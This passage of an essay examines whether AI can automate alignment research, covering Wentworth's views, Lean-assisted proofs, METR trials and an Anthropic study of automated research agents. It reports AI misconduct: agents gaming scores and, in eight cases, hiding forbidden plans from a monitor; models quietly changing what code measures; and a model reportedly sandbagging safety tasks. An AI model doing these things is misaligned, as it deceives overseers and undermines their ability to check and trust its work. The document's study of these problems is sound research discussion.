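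Kosoy also considered training an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible, but she noted that people who know little about alignment can't test whether that training carries over to alignment research. She thought a cautious lab could still benefit from outsourcing if it moved one step at a time, reflected for a long time on each proposal and had strong safeguards against deception. Nobody yet knows how to build those safeguards. A reckless lab might ask its AI for a plan and follow it.

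### How far people can check the work

Wentworth later decided that this was the main difference between his views and Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers objects in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He believes that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for the flaws, so manufacturers don't fix them. He expects outsourced alignment research to go wrong in the same way, though he still gives it a significant chance of succeeding.

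One reader had the opposite experience and kept finding clever features while learning more about popular products. Neither the reader nor Wentworth had counted cases, and Wentworth admitted that a proper test would take a lot of resources. Another commenter said Wentworth had misrepresented Christiano, who doesn't think checking is easy in general.

When challenged on whether most important properties are hard to check, Wentworth said that one hard-to-check property is enough if people will die when the system lacks it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations the way ours does. He answers the comparison with Boeing the same way, since a single hidden flaw in an AI system could be fatal.

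A commenter in a related discussion thought clients could often avoid cases that are hard to judge. A client who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need very precise instruments to judge one barely over six inches, but can just ask for a taller one. This works for much research, where a client can reject anything unclear and ask again. It works badly for deception, because a client who keeps asking for a system that seems more honest may get one that is better at seeming honest.

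Leike prefers to have an AI assistant help the person doing the checking. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he describes a model that points out possible bugs in code written by another model. A person can confirm a bug much more easily than find it. This works well for the bugs the assistant reports, but if it reports none, the person still doesn't know whether the code is sound.

One reader suggested requiring an AI to prove that its alignment work is valid. Even mathematical proof, which looks like the safest thing to hand over, has a limitation here, because checking a proof doesn't show whether its definitions are right. An example Wentworth gave a different reader shows how this could fail. Suppose an AI gives Wentworth a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him, judged by his own long-term values. He could check every step and still not know whether to believe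 it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions describe them.

David Demitri Africa lists five things that determine how quickly AI can automate a research task: how easily people can check the output, how well they can specify the task, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. Coding an experiment scores well on most of these, while finding an operationalization scores badly on at least the first three. Africa concludes, and Wentworth would probably agree, that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in researchers with good taste.

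Anthropic considers it comparatively safe to automate alignment research where an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. It cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous when flawed human judgment misses its errors. But a fix could raise the benchmark score without making the system safer, which would be an example of getting what we measure, one of Wentworth's hard problems.

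*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests first using AI systems to automate experimental research, then having them help automate conceptual work. If their experiments produced better ways of checking conceptual work, Wentworth's client would be better able to judge that work. But someone would still have to decide what the experiments should measure.

Wentworth now hands over some of his own work on this basis. In 2026 he was letting language models search for proofs with Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step. He describes the search as close to brute force, with very little of the kind of thinking he does himself, and says it works because Lean rejects the failures. He avoids uses where the model seems to be thinking with him or for him, which he finds addictive and bad for the mind. Another researcher asks instead whether you could defend the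 result alone at a whiteboard, and admits to almost never passing that test.

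## Judging whether AI has sped up the work

Wentworth has reported several times on how much language models help him, and for most of that time he was unimpressed. His change of mind in 2026 is therefore more interesting than praise from someone who had always liked the models.

### Wentworth's reports from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell used language models mainly in place of a search engine and for short pieces of standard code. Several people suspected that the pair were just bad at using the models. One of these people, a programmer named Ray, came to look at a coding problem that a model was failing to help with. He concluded that their problems were quite a bit more complicated than his, and that the models probably did worse on them.

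In 2025 Wentworth compared language models to smartphones. People used to tell him he would fall behind without a phone, but he felt that he was staying in place while they went backwards. Heavy users of language models also seemed to him to be "mostly moving backwards".

Wentworth was still dismissive in the spring of 2026. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, he says that Lorell tries to hand something to a model at least once a day. Occasionally a model could finish a technically dense proof by combining known facts. But Wentworth found the models "almost always useless" for anything novel, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

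That summer he reported that within about four months, language models had begun to speed up meaningful parts of the work "in a big way". Much of his work by then was interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network. Early in the year, Claude Code had become good enough that he never needed to write the code for his daily experiments himself. But he still found Claude's interpretations of the results and its suggestions for what to try next "mostly useless".

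So his opinion of the models' ideas barely changed, but he did change his mind about their coding and proofs. In 2023, he had said that coding and proof tools would do little to relieve his bottleneck.

His old figures suggest that faster coding would speed up his work only a little, since he spent far longer choosing experiments than writing them. The most likely explanation for a bigger gain is that he now does different work. He had spent several months mostly running interpretability experiments, and he says the models have changed what he and Lorell do as well as how they do it. Someone running experiments spends a larger share of their time coding than someone looking for a definition. His estimate may have been right for his research in 2023 without accounting for the research that becomes attractive once code takes almost no effort to write.

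These experiments also suit the models because each is a small, separate program that produces graphs, and Wentworth thinks he can usually tell from the graphs if the code is wrong. Another researcher who works this way warned that newer models are better at making a wrong result look right, for instance by changing what the program measures without telling the user.

### Two bounty problems

The gain in proofs is easier to check, because Wentworth and Lorell had posted two unsolved problems in 2025 and offered $500 for each.

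One concerns two versions of a natural latent. In the theorem about Alice and Bob, you can work out the latent from either observable alone, and Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent deterministic. A stochastic natural latent can contain some randomness. It must still satisfy mediation, but the redundancy condition is looser. Once you know one observable, the other adds no information about the latent. This means I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0, where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

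Suppose you roll a biased die 500 times, then 500 times more. Once you know the exact bias, seeing the first set of rolls doesn't help you predict the second. You can also estimate the bias nearly as well from either set as from both together, so the bias is approximately a stochastic natural latent. But you can't work out the bias to ten decimal places from 500 rolls, so it isn't a deterministic one. You could round the bias, but if you round too much, the two sets are no longer independent given the rounded value.

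Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent with small errors exists, there is also a deterministic one whose errors are only a few times larger. If this is true, they could use the simpler, deterministic kind without losing much generality.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes being "bottlenecked pretty hard" on this problem and spending most of four months working on it. A proof was announced in August 2025, but two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, found an invalid step that nobody could repair. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, a report on further failed attempts, suggests that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem "in the next year or two".

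It took about a year. Lorell spent roughly a month trying ways to get language models to write the proof in Lean, and in the summer of 2026 he proved that the deterministic errors need not total more than 1,771 times the stochastic ones. Someone who had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand confirmed that Lorell's proof covers that version too. Within weeks other people, also using models, had lowered the factor to 698 and then to 96. Numerical experiments suggest the true value is about 2.

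The size of the factor matters a great deal. Say each observable is a single yes-or-no value and the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits. A factor of 1,771 then guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with errors of at most 1.77 bits. That guarantee is worthless, because a constant latent already has an error of at most 1 bit. A factor of 96 lowers the bound to 0.096 bits, and a factor of 2 would lower it to 0.002.

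The other bounty was about variables that satisfy the looser redundancy condition, whether or not they satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that for any two observables, one such variable captures nearly everything that all the others do. Grisha Pochuev, an independent researcher, found a counterexample, again with a lot of help from language models and Lean. Wentworth thought it was worth $300 of the $500. When he wrote his report, he was about 80% confident that both problems were settled.

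Thanks to Lean, nobody had to read the failed attempts. In 2025, a commenter had sketched a possible counterexample to the same conjecture and asked OpenAI's model o3 to fill in the details. The commenter then left the result unchecked, worn out from looking for the error in the model's work.

The episode counts against Wentworth's 2023 verdict on theorem provers. In 2025, a missing proof, rather than a missing definition, held him and Lorell up for four months, and a good enough prover would have sped up the whole project. A researcher's bottleneck can change, so a tool that looks useless one year may be needed the next.

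They also got less from the prover than they would have from a proof of their own. Wentworth hadn't looked at Lorell's proof when he reported it, and Lorell hadn't gone through its inner workings carefully. One reader asked why the problem has no common-sense proof, and whether this means a piece of theory is missing or the conjecture itself is unnatural. Lorell had no idea and hoped a simpler proof would show why. Another contributor, who had spent a lot of computing time on extending the result, didn't think it was particularly important for the wider research agenda.

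### Faster, or just different

Abram Demski went through a similar change. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* he had complained that models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarized it back to him. In 2026 he spent two months on what he calls vibe research with a collaborator, Anson Berns, and Claude did most of the mathematics. They used logical inductors, idealized reasoners that gradually improve their beliefs about mathematical statements, to study when people can justifiably trust an AI. Demski felt that he could now "just keep going and keep making progress".

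But he couldn't confidently say that this was faster than the old way. Working with Claude made him think more about intuitions and less about the mathematics, so he found it hard to guess how long he would have taken alone. He also hadn't yet read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements, and he was slowly writing out the results himself to make sure he understood them. He expected a rough draft to take at least two more weeks.

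Demski has to check that the statement in Lean matches the English explanation, that the explanation matches the intuition he started from, and that the intuition matches reality. Lean checks none of this. By questioning Claude, he had several times found big gaps between what it claimed and what Lean had verified. Someone who extended Lorell's theorem to more than two observables had the same problem. Lean accepted the proof, but the author later noticed that it dealt with a weaker kind of natural latent than intended, and had to add the rest.

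Demski also points out that an impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard, but now anyone can have an AI make one. He concludes that human discernment is still a bottleneck, which is close to what Wentworth said in 2023 about operationalizations.

The mathematician Terence Tao has explained why the gain is so hard to measure. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the papers he writes today would take him five times longer without AI. They contain more code, more plots and deeper literature searches. But he wouldn't have written such papers without AI, and a paper like the ones he wrote in 2020 would take him almost as long now, even with AI. He still solves the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper.

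Suppose an old-style paper takes Tao 100 hours with or without AI, and the extras would take 400 hours by hand but almost none with AI. He is then about five times as fast at writing the papers he writes now, but no faster at writing the papers he used to write. The real benefit is between the two, since he never thought the extras were worth 400 hours. Wentworth's multiplier leaves out such extras, so it would be close to the lower figure for someone who works like Tao.

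Counting papers would miss this kind of gain. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) looks at how many papers researchers post to the preprint server arXiv and finds "pretty weak" evidence of a big acceleration.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. One possible reason is that AI produces working code almost at once, and people don't keep track of the time they then spend fixing it and fitting it into the existing software.

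METR ran a second trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though the margin of error for each group included zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial left out some of the work where AI helps most.

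METR's first trial is a reason to put little weight on a researcher's feeling of being faster. Wentworth's report has better support than a feeling, because with the models' help, Lorell solved a problem that several capable people had failed to solve. But Lorell had also thought about the problem for an extra year, so some of the credit may be his. We also can't estimate from one theorem how much faster the research as a whole is going.

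### Agents that run alignment experiments

Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes a more ambitious test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments on their own. They gave the agents ten ways a model can misbehave, each with three to five public benchmarks, and small open models that scored poorly on those benchmarks.

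First, four agents surveyed the literature. Then five others, the automated researchers, worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would choose a method, write it up as a short paper, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and all five could see one another's scores and code. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied its answers from a stronger model.

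The score on each benchmark is how far training moved the model from its untrained result toward a perfect one, as a percentage of that gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30% overall, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
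|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
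| Power seeking | Does harm to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods did better in almost all the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

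Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method outperformed theirs on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' best methods closed 85%.

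The comparison favored the agents, though. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents typically tried 150 or more methods and kept the best. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. A researcher might well fix that kind of fault after seeing one result. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison.

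A second test fits Wentworth's critique less well. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea, telling the agents to try it faithfully before moving on, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well. If experienced researchers knew which directions were promising and the agents didn't, the runs with human ideas should have done better.

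Expert knowledge still reached the agents in other ways. Both sets of runs began with the same survey of published work. When Chen and colleagues left it out of a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though this was a single run, so the drop could be chance. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% used one published technique. People also chose the failures and the benchmarks, and inspected examples from each benchmark by hand. This mattered because when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to others.

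The benchmarks are what Wentworth calls operationalizations. Producing them is the step that takes him longest, and the agents started after it was done, so the experiment can't show whether they could have managed that step without an expert. The failures in the table also differ from his hard problems, even where they share a name. The deception benchmarks test whether a small model will state a falsehood when someone pushes it to, not whether it behaves well only while doing so benefits it.

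This is only a mild test of his demand that a fix survive optimization pressure. Picking the best of 150 methods applies about 7 bits of optimization, and the largest model in the transfer tests had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. Sonnet's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, though the score again covers only the ten chosen failures.

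There were also small signs of the problem Wentworth calls "getting what we measure". The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. They passed anyway because the test was too small to distinguish such a drop from noise. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

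### Which research has sped up

In his essay on safely automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. The easiest kind to check has a number that should go up. Ordinary experimental science is harder to check, but people have a good record of judging it. Often the only way to check conceptual research is to think about it, and alignment researchers still disagree about which of their existing work is any good. Formal methods offer another way to check work, as in Lorell's proof.

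Anthropic's experiment is of the easiest kind. Claude's help with Wentworth's interpretability code supports ordinary experimental science, and Wentworth still decides what the results mean. No results so far show a comparable gain in conceptual research. Demski's project comes closest, but he doesn't know whether it went faster.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work slightly differently, into experiments, conceptual research, and direct work on making a particular system more aligned, such as Claude Sonnet 5's training of Claude Opus 4.8. He counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although the people who run the experiments usually do it and often find it the hardest part. He expects companies to automate experiments anyway, because the same abilities speed up AI research in general. Good measures would then become more valuable, because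 much more labour would be available to pursue them.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants a large public benchmark of safety research tasks so that AI companies will compete on it. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, but they would have more time for that if agents did the rest. The benchmark might also reveal when a model is holding back. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks, which would make AI look less useful for this work than it could be.

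Cotton-Barratt warns that people may be better at reasoning about which training methods produce an aligned system than at measuring how aligned a system is. If so, a company that let its agents pursue the best available score could end up with a worse system than if it had followed its researchers' best guess.
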